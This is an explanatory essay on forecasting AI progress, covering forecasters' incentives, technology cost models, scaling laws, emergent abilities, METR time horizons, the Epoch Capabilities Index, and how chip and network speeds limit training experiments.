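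**Financial and ideological interests.** OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but a forecaster who uses a developer's reported scores has to trust someone with a stake in them. Meta tuned a chatbot for conversational style and entered it in a popular public ranking, but the version it released to the public was substantially different.

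Ideological commitment can distort forecasts as much as money can. Sempere describes debates in late 2021 involving MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, in which participants disagreed deeply about the future but did not make a series of large bets. He argues that some theories of how AI will end in disaster imply too little about the next few years for their supporters to bet on. Someone can hold such a theory for decades without being proved wrong. Prizes for accuracy don't fully solve this, because a forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will make everyone unimaginably rich would receive the prize when they need the money least.

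Kahneman and Klein found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may judge unpaid bills well but miss signs of fraud. People go wrong when their skill at one task makes them confident about another, as Hinton did when he went from judging what neural networks could learn to predicting how many radiologists hospitals would need.

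Generalists are not necessarily better forecasters. Sempere cites the programmer Dan Luu's review of well-known futurists, in which the relatively accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and had learned from their past errors. Many of the experts Tetlock studied, by contrast, were answering questions outside their own fields. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting human-level AI.

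Forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate became a plan for the whole industry. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. Warnings can also speed up what they warn about. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI known for warning about the dangers of AI, had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up its arrival. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

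A forecast can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If a high estimate of some danger leads governments to prevent it, the forecaster will look like an alarmist. Organisers could instead ask for the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but they can't score the answer once somebody does.

### A habit that suits short questions

Forecasters who do well in geopolitical tournaments tend to learn that things change more slowly than people expect. Sempere, whose group makes such forecasts, thinks this lesson may mislead them over longer periods. The questions in the tournament Tetlock's team won generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Few governments fall and few wars start in a given six months, so people who expect little to happen are usually right.

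The length of a forecast matters when growth is exponential. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast of no change is about 6% too low after a month, too low by a factor of two after a year, and too low by a factor of about a thousand after ten years. Someone who has practised only on short-term questions has never seen the larger errors.

A forecaster who gives worse probabilities can have a better track record. Sempere imagines a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, there is about a two-in-three chance that none will occur in 20 years. If none does, someone who said 0% every year will score slightly better than someone who correctly said 2%.

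This may be part of why superforecasters in 2022 expected less from AI than specialists did. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sempere's group also built its reputation on short-term questions and expects faster change from AI than those superforecasters did. The forecast therefore depends partly on which good forecasters are asked.

### The random-walk model of technology costs

Engineers and economists have much longer records for other technologies. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) collected the yearly costs of 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. It then tested how well someone in the past could have forecast those costs without knowing anything about the technologies themselves.

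Their model uses the logarithm of cost, so that equal steps mean equal percentage changes:

next year's log cost = this year's log cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. The shock is a random change that differs from year to year. The model is called a random walk with drift because each year's change starts from the previous year's price. If a shortage makes solar panels unusually expensive this year, the model predicts that the price will resume falling from the new level rather than return to its old trend line.

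Suppose a forecaster has m years of data and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. The obvious method is to take the average change over the m years and extend it. Two errors then arise. The future will bring τ new shocks, and if each has variance K², together they contribute τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is the average of m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and extending the drift over τ years multiplies this by τ², giving τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives:

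variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead, 20 years of data give 5 + 25/20 = 6.25, and five years of data give 5 + 25/5 = 10. The next table adds a forecaster with two years of data. It also converts each result into a typical error for two technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K (0.15 for solar panels and 0.83 for DNA sequencing). An error of "× or ÷ 1.5" means the true cost could easily be one and a half times the forecast, or two-thirds of it.

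| Years of data (m) | τ + τ²/m for τ = 5 | Typical error, solar panels | Typical error, DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.25 | × or ÷ 1.5 | × or ÷ 8 |
| 5 | 10 | × or ÷ 1.6 | × or ÷ 14 |
| 2 | 17.5 | × or ÷ 1.9 | × or ÷ 32 |

Forecast errors are much larger for DNA sequencing than for solar panels because sequencing costs fell by more than half in a typical year, compared with about 10% for solar panels, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically. The errors are closer when measured in years of progress. With 20 years of data, the typical error is nearly four years for solar panels and about two and a half for DNA sequencing.

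The formula gives strong reason for caution about trends fitted to two or three years of data, which are common in AI. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true trend. With two years of data and a five-year forecast, uncertainty about the trend accounts for 12.5 of the total 17.5.

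More frequent measurements don't improve the estimate of drift, which in this model depends only on the first and last values. Twenty-four monthly figures give the same 17.5 as two yearly ones. More frequent measurements do help with estimating the size of the shocks, which a forecaster also has to do. Farmer and Lafond correct for the uncertainty in that estimate with the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles the expected squared error, relative to the estimated shocks, when m is 5. The factor has no meaningful value when m is 3 or less, so someone with three yearly changes can draw a trend line but has almost no basis for deciding how wide the interval around it should be.

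Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past data, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. Forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they tested in detail. Old data thus remained useful for these technologies even though some trends had changed abruptly. Whether old data is also useful for forecasting AI depends on whether AI's recent, faster trend has replaced the old one.

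### Experts against formulas on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and the rest from two simple formulas. One formula extends the cost trend over time, while the other, Wright's law, assumes that costs fall as total production grows.

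The formulas' middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the formulas' ranges contained those costs much more often. The experts also gave narrower ranges for most 2030 costs, so they were still more confident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier reviews of technology forecasts that found the same overconfidence.

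Both the experts and the formulas expected too little progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that couldn't be seen in past data. Experts may also have been afraid of looking foolish. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though this has happened with solar power.

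Experts sometimes overestimate technological progress. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of roughly three. Meng's study is also limited evidence of a general tendency to underestimate progress, because its six technologies are related and all the forecasts were checked against a single year. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, makes this point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

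Experts seem more useful when they answer questions closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised for each site. Researchers then use data on similar technologies to convert the ratings into a cost forecast. In a test on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The equivalent for AI would be to ask researchers what is holding a system back, then use a model to forecast the date.

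### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some of these lessons also apply to AI. AI forecasters also extend exponential trends, have often been less accurate than simple rules and tend to give intervals that are too narrow. A sudden rise in investment can make past data a poor guide for AI as well as for other technologies. The choice of formula is also a problem for any young technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally reasonable models gave materially different cost forecasts even when they assumed the same rate of learning.

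But Farmer and Lafond's method needs a unit that keeps its meaning for decades, such as dollars per watt. A modern television is so much better than an old one that their prices are hard to compare, and Farmer and Lafond kept such cases only because they would otherwise have had little data left. Sempere points out that "FLOP per dollar" depends on how precise the arithmetic is and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The dollar amount can also be unclear, for instance when a chip company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the company's chips.

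AI capability has no agreed unit. A gain of ten points on one benchmark can't be converted into points on another. Researchers can track the cost of reaching a fixed score, which is the closest equivalent to dollars per watt, but this helps only with abilities that AI already has. Solar cells already produced electricity in 1956, at $256 a watt, so forecasters only had to predict the price. The most important AI forecasts are about when a system will first be able to do something, regardless of price.

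## What training scale and past trends say about capability

Researchers can extrapolate one measure of a language model's performance over a huge range. This measure, the loss, is the model's average error in predicting text. Developers train a model by having it predict each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in seven gives a loss of about 1.95, and certainty about the right token gives a loss of zero. Researchers also convert the average loss into a number called perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone picking among seven equally likely tokens.

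### A formula for prediction error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the compute. Some of their trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then put size and data into one formula, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

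loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can remove, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what somebody will write next. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and limited training data. Hoffmann's team estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. Researchers at Epoch AI later got somewhat different constants from the same experiments, so the formula's general form is more reliable than the exact values of its constants.

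The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need 100 times the compute. That would halve the part of the loss that training can remove, but the total would fall by only 6%, to about 1.81.

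Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team later found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used about as much compute. The Kaplan team's scaling law had fitted its data well, but it led developers to build models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on.

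OpenAI used the method to predict the loss of GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company's researchers trained smaller models in the same way, fitted a curve of loss against compute and extended it. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. But OpenAI controlled the training method, and it was predicting loss, which few users care about.

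The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any particular skill. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 requires multiplying long numbers, and learning to do so cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0003, too little to notice on a graph, though the model has gone from useless to reliable at multiplication. OpenAI also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a simple programming test. But on another test, where models judge whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

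### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that appeared unexpectedly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of short sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If abilities generally arrive this way, a forecaster who sees only near-zero scores can't tell how much larger a model must be to succeed.

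In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of the sudden jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they instead counted the wrong digits in each answer, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also showed that the small models did better than chance.

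For example, if a scoring rule counts a ten-step task as finished only when every step is right, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A large improvement in the success rate per step, from 50% to 70%, barely changes the score for whole tasks, but an improvement from 85% to 95% triples it.

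The jump still matters to anyone who needs a finished program, since nine correct steps and one wrong one may be useless. Schaeffer's explanation offers a way to predict the jump by measuring accuracy on each step, but only for tasks that someone has already thought of and can divide into steps. The calculation can also mislead because it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors aren't. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes can finish long tasks more often than the table implies.

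*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn from small training runs, concludes that choosing metrics carefully removes some irregular results but not all of them. On some tasks performance falls as models get larger, and on others it falls and then recovers.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data to check how often the loss of small models predicts the task scores of larger ones. After a suitable transformation of the scores, the relationship was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. A forecaster who assumes a straight line by default will therefore be wrong more often than right, though the other 61% of cases may have followed other predictable shapes. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also completely change the trend.

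Loss tracks ability much more closely when developers hold the training text fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work from 2025 in which models with the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size, design and the way they split text into tokens. This helps a company compare its own experiments, but it helps outsiders less because developers change their data between generations and rarely publish it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and proposed that companies use such figures to track the pace of AI. Comparing companies by perplexity would run into the same data problem.

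### Small scores and missing abilities

Todd makes the common mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain. It is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%. Percentages can't keep doubling, but the odds of solving a problem can. The odds go from 1:49 to 1:24 in the first case and from 1:9 to 1:4 in the second, slightly more than doubling each time.

A forecast depends heavily on the scale used to extrapolate test scores. If a score rose from 2% to 4% last year, a straight line adds two points a year and reaches 50% in 23 years. If the odds of a correct answer double every year instead, the score passes 50% in less than five. Neither forecast deserves much confidence when the score is so low. On a test of 50 problems, 2% is one problem and 4% is two, so the whole trend may come from one lucky answer. Epoch AI notes that models with very different abilities can get almost the same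 score when scores are near 0% or 100%.

When AI can't do a task at all, forecasters have no scores to extrapolate from. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI already does with some competence. He objects that forecasters then picture future AI as a better version of today's. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would do best at work for which a programmer could specify rules. Neural networks soon learned tasks that nobody could write rules for. Later in the decade, some economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions, shortly before it began to produce pictures and essays. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's important abilities that did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

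Erdil finds the same mistake in a well-known 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, and applied a productivity gain of about 18% to each. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that changes little, but it leaves out tasks that AI will first learn to do during those ten years, and he expects most of the gains to come from them.

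Erdil's alternative begins with the human brain, which shows that a system can do these tasks with about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and, over the first 30 years of life, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. AI developers already have that much compute but lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil supposes that finding one would take between the amount of compute developers have already used, at most about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats the required amount as equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range. He expects the total compute used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen factors of ten and gives a 20% chance of finding such a method by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above that because companies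 can make up for a worse method with more compute.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption of equal likelihood, which is based only on ignorance. Someone who thought the last ten factors of ten were unnecessary would get 60% from the same reasoning. The calculation does improve on Moravec's by treating the missing method as a separate requirement instead of expecting it to follow from faster hardware. It is more useful as a reason not to rule out new abilities than as a way to predict when they will arrive.

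### Compute spent while answering

Erdil's own example of a break that extrapolation would miss is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Until then, forecasters mostly related a model's scores to the compute used to train it. OpenAI's o1 models also use a lot of compute on each answer. They write out many intermediate steps, try different approaches and check the results before replying. Developers teach them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

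On the ten-step task, a model that gets 70% of steps right but finds and fixes half its errors ends up with 85% of them right. Correcting these errors raises its success rate on the whole task from 3% to 20% without making the model larger. A curve fitted to training compute alone does not account for this gain, however accurately it describes older models.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and ordinary model V3 make an unusually clean comparison because the Chinese company built both on the same base model. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. The best ordinary models had been gaining about 6 points a year. The comparison can't separate the effect of R1's extra training from that of its longer answers, but it rules out a larger base model as the cause of the difference. GPT-4.5, a later ordinary model from OpenAI,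 scored 137.6, about five points below the o1 model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

Fox observes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that breakthroughs like reasoning training are hard to anticipate and that another could speed progress up again. But if the gains from reasoning training run out before anyone finds another source of improvement, a trend fitted to the years since 2024 will overestimate future progress.

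### How METR measures a time horizon

No single test stays useful long enough to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores for the AI of 2035, because no test hard enough for it exists. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) addresses this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

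METR's researchers began with three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The easiest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which experts make progress over eight hours. People with relevant experience did the tasks against the clock. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve relating its success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has a simple form:

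odds of success = (h / t)<sup>β</sup>

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and β is 1, its odds of success are 2 to 1 on a four-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work, and the model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

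METR's 2025 paper found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The new estimates of the doubling time depended on how far back the data went. The next table projects each estimate two years forward from a horizon of five hours, about the record at the time.

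| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | A five-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | about 66 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | about 240 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times | about 1,470 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the three results equal less than two weeks, six weeks and about nine months of work. All three come from one organisation's data on one measure. The shortest doubling time is also based on the shortest history, and trends fitted to a couple of years of data are the least reliable under Farmer and Lafond's formula.

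The choice of tasks matters almost as much. With the old set, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days, which implies about 100-fold growth in two years instead of 300-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. In March 2026, a correction to its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of growth at the 2023 rate. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at 129 days in November, so the correction hardly changed the slope.

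The time a task takes a human may not be an even measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the reanalysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

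Fithian's result casts doubt on some of the early growth in the time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The increase from GPT-4 to o1 was almost entirely within the range where a longer horizon took little extra capability. But the increase from o1 to GPT-5, a doubling about every 110 days, was in a range where Fithian did not find this effect. If anything, his result makes the improvement since 2024 look more impressive than the improvement before it.

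### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the source of the DeepSeek scores, links benchmarks through the models that have taken them. If one model has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores show how much harder the second is, and researchers can then compare models that took only one of them. Epoch AI does this for all its data at once. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, and finds the values that best fit the scores it has:

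logarithm of the odds implied by the score = s × (C − d)

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Other models' scores can shift by a few points when new results come in, even if nobody has retested those models. A score also doesn't show specialisation, so a system that is excellent at one subject may rank low.

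Combining tests doesn't remove the faults they share. Developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of openly downloadable models do this more than others. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running tests itself and using independent rankings, which include unfavorable scores. Some tests also contain wrong answers. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions had an error, so a model may gain the last few points below 100% by matching the test's mistakes.

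By November 2026 the highest ECI score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia. That is 24 points above GPT-5's score 15 months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year. Epoch AI had measured a steady gain of 14 points a year for the best models between September 2024 and the summer of 2026. Globaia asks whether the November jump is a one-off, and one new model isn't enough evidence to tell.

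### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the later ECI growth rate of 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. The two results are not fully independent, because both organisations were measuring the same few leading models.

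Epoch AI notes that the estimated break in the ECI roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the first one came out five months after the break. In Epoch AI's table, the record for non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by almost 8 points in the next eight months, to 134.3. Non-reasoning models were therefore already improving faster before reasoning models took the lead. The dates are too imprecise to show much more, since the scores have margins of error of several points and one strong release can move the apparent break by months.

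The trend may have changed again in October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. Globaia reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. According to METR, the lower figure may be nearer the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and was partly catching up, but it may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

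### The ceiling of the measurement

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee points out that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could have been anything from no better than the one it replaced to capable of more than a week's work.

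In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour result literally. METR's collection has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR had to guess the human time for many of the long ones because nobody had been timed doing them. Still, the result persuaded her within two months that her forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year was much too low. The record reached roughly 17 hours in April, but METR warns that its January task set can't give reliable values above 16 hours.

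METR responded in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

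These results support an old complaint about the time horizon. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were too unlike real work. A program had to be able to grade every answer, which ruled out most questions of taste. No task involved other agents, very few had a penalty for mistakes, and limited resources seldom mattered. He also objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group. METR itself had listed the differences between its tasks and real work, so the disagreement is mainly about how much they matter. The differences needn't affect the slope if they inflate every model's time horizon by the same factor, but they could make the hours far too high.

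OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was therefore around three hours in October, while the record on METR's tasks had been about 17 hours six months earlier. Success also varied greatly by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

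In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do and that the gap is widening. The first claim is well supported. Converting the ECI's 24-point gain since GPT-5 into doublings would give a time horizon of more than 80 hours, far longer than what OpenAI's researchers were seeing, even allowing for the score of 174 belonging to another company's model.

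The claim that the gap is widening depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Naam uses 80%, and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But by the published success rates, the odds of success roughly tripled on both groups of tasks between March and October. If doubling a task's length halves the odds, as in the earlier example, the 50% horizon also roughly tripled, doubling every four to five months. That is close to METR's pace, though from a much lower starting point. Seven months of one company's estimates can't establish a trend, but they suggest that a forecaster could be right about how fast AI is improving and still be wrong by years about when it will do a given job.

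## How faster chips and networks shorten experiments

AI developers find better training methods largely by trying them. A researcher has an idea, trains a model to test it, studies the result and decides what to try next. The length of this research cycle depends partly on how long the test runs, which a simple formula gives:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × fraction of peak achieved)

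The last term is needed because chips never sustain their advertised speed for a whole run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) assumes that training achieves 40% of that speed on average.

An experiment of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter per token. The next table shows how long this takes on 1,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, for three successive chips from NVIDIA, which receives most of the world's spending on AI chips.

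| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 7.2× |
| Speed of reading memory, TB/s | 1.6 | 3.35 | 8 | 5.1× |
| Speed of links to nearby chips, GB/s | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 3× |
| Power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 2.5× |
| Time for the experiment | 22 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours | 7.2× faster |
| Experiments in 30 days, one after another | 32 | 102 | 233 | 7.2× |

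NVIDIA's published peak speeds for the A100 and H100 aren't directly comparable. The company lists 312 trillion operations per second for the A100, and its H100 datasheet gives 1,979 trillion. The H100 figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because developers have set numbers in them to zero. Ordinary training can't use this shortcut, so the right figure is half as large. The H100 is therefore about three times as fast as the A100, rather than the six times implied by the published figures.

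SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the B200's speed as 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This agrees with NVIDIA's figure of 72,000 trillion for a machine with eight B200s, which assumes sparsity and 8-bit numbers. Dividing by eight for the chips, by two for sparsity and by two again for 16-bit numbers gives 2,250 trillion. The link speeds and power figures come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

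Going from 32 experiments a month to 233 would greatly speed up a research project, but researchers also need time between experiments. If they take eight hours to study each result and prepare the next test, they complete about 24 cycles a month on A100s and 65 on B200s, so chips seven times as fast allow only 2.7 times as many cycles. Teams can avoid some of the waiting by running independent experiments in parallel, and for that, more chips work as well as faster ones.

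Faster chips shorten an experiment of a given size, but they needn't shorten the experiments a leading company most wants to run, because useful experiments tend to grow. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers want their tests to grow along with their biggest models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while Pilz and colleagues found that the largest AI computers became 2.5 times as fast each year. If experiments grew fivefold and the computers running them only 2.5-fold, the time each experiment takes would double every year. Between 2019 and 2025, developers let their biggest training runs get about 1.4 times as long each year.

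### What the chips have to exchange

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of text and the chips calculate a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the loss. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work among the chips, and developers of large models combine them.

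| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, which processes its own share of the text | Gradients, at every step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Several complete layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", parts that each process only some tokens | Tokens on their way to and from the right expert |

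In data parallelism, the copies of the model must stay identical, so the chips have to add up all their gradients and each must receive the total. The most efficient methods do this in two stages. First, each chip adds up a different portion of the gradients across all the chips, and then the chips send one another these totals. With N chips, each receives 2(N − 1)/N numbers per parameter, which is nearly two when N is large.

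The model with 10 billion parameters has 20 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so every chip must receive about 40 GB per step. An H100's links to the other chips in its machine carry 900 GB/s counting both directions, so data arrives at 450 GB/s and the exchange takes 0.09 seconds. Between machines, a common network link carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. If each chip has one such link, the same exchange takes 0.8 seconds.

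If the arithmetic for a step takes one second on H100s and the exchange begins only afterwards, the step takes 1.09 seconds with the fast links and 1.8 seconds with the slow ones. B200s would cut the arithmetic to 0.44 seconds, but the step would still take 1.24 seconds with the slow links. A developer who bought chips 2.3 times as fast and kept the slow links would train only 1.45 times as fast, and the new chips would sit idle for almost two-thirds of the time.

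This is close to a worst case. Engineers usually add up the gradients inside each machine first, so that each of its eight chips sends only an eighth of the total over the slow network. They also send some gradients while the chips are still calculating others. Developers can also design the model to suit the hardware.

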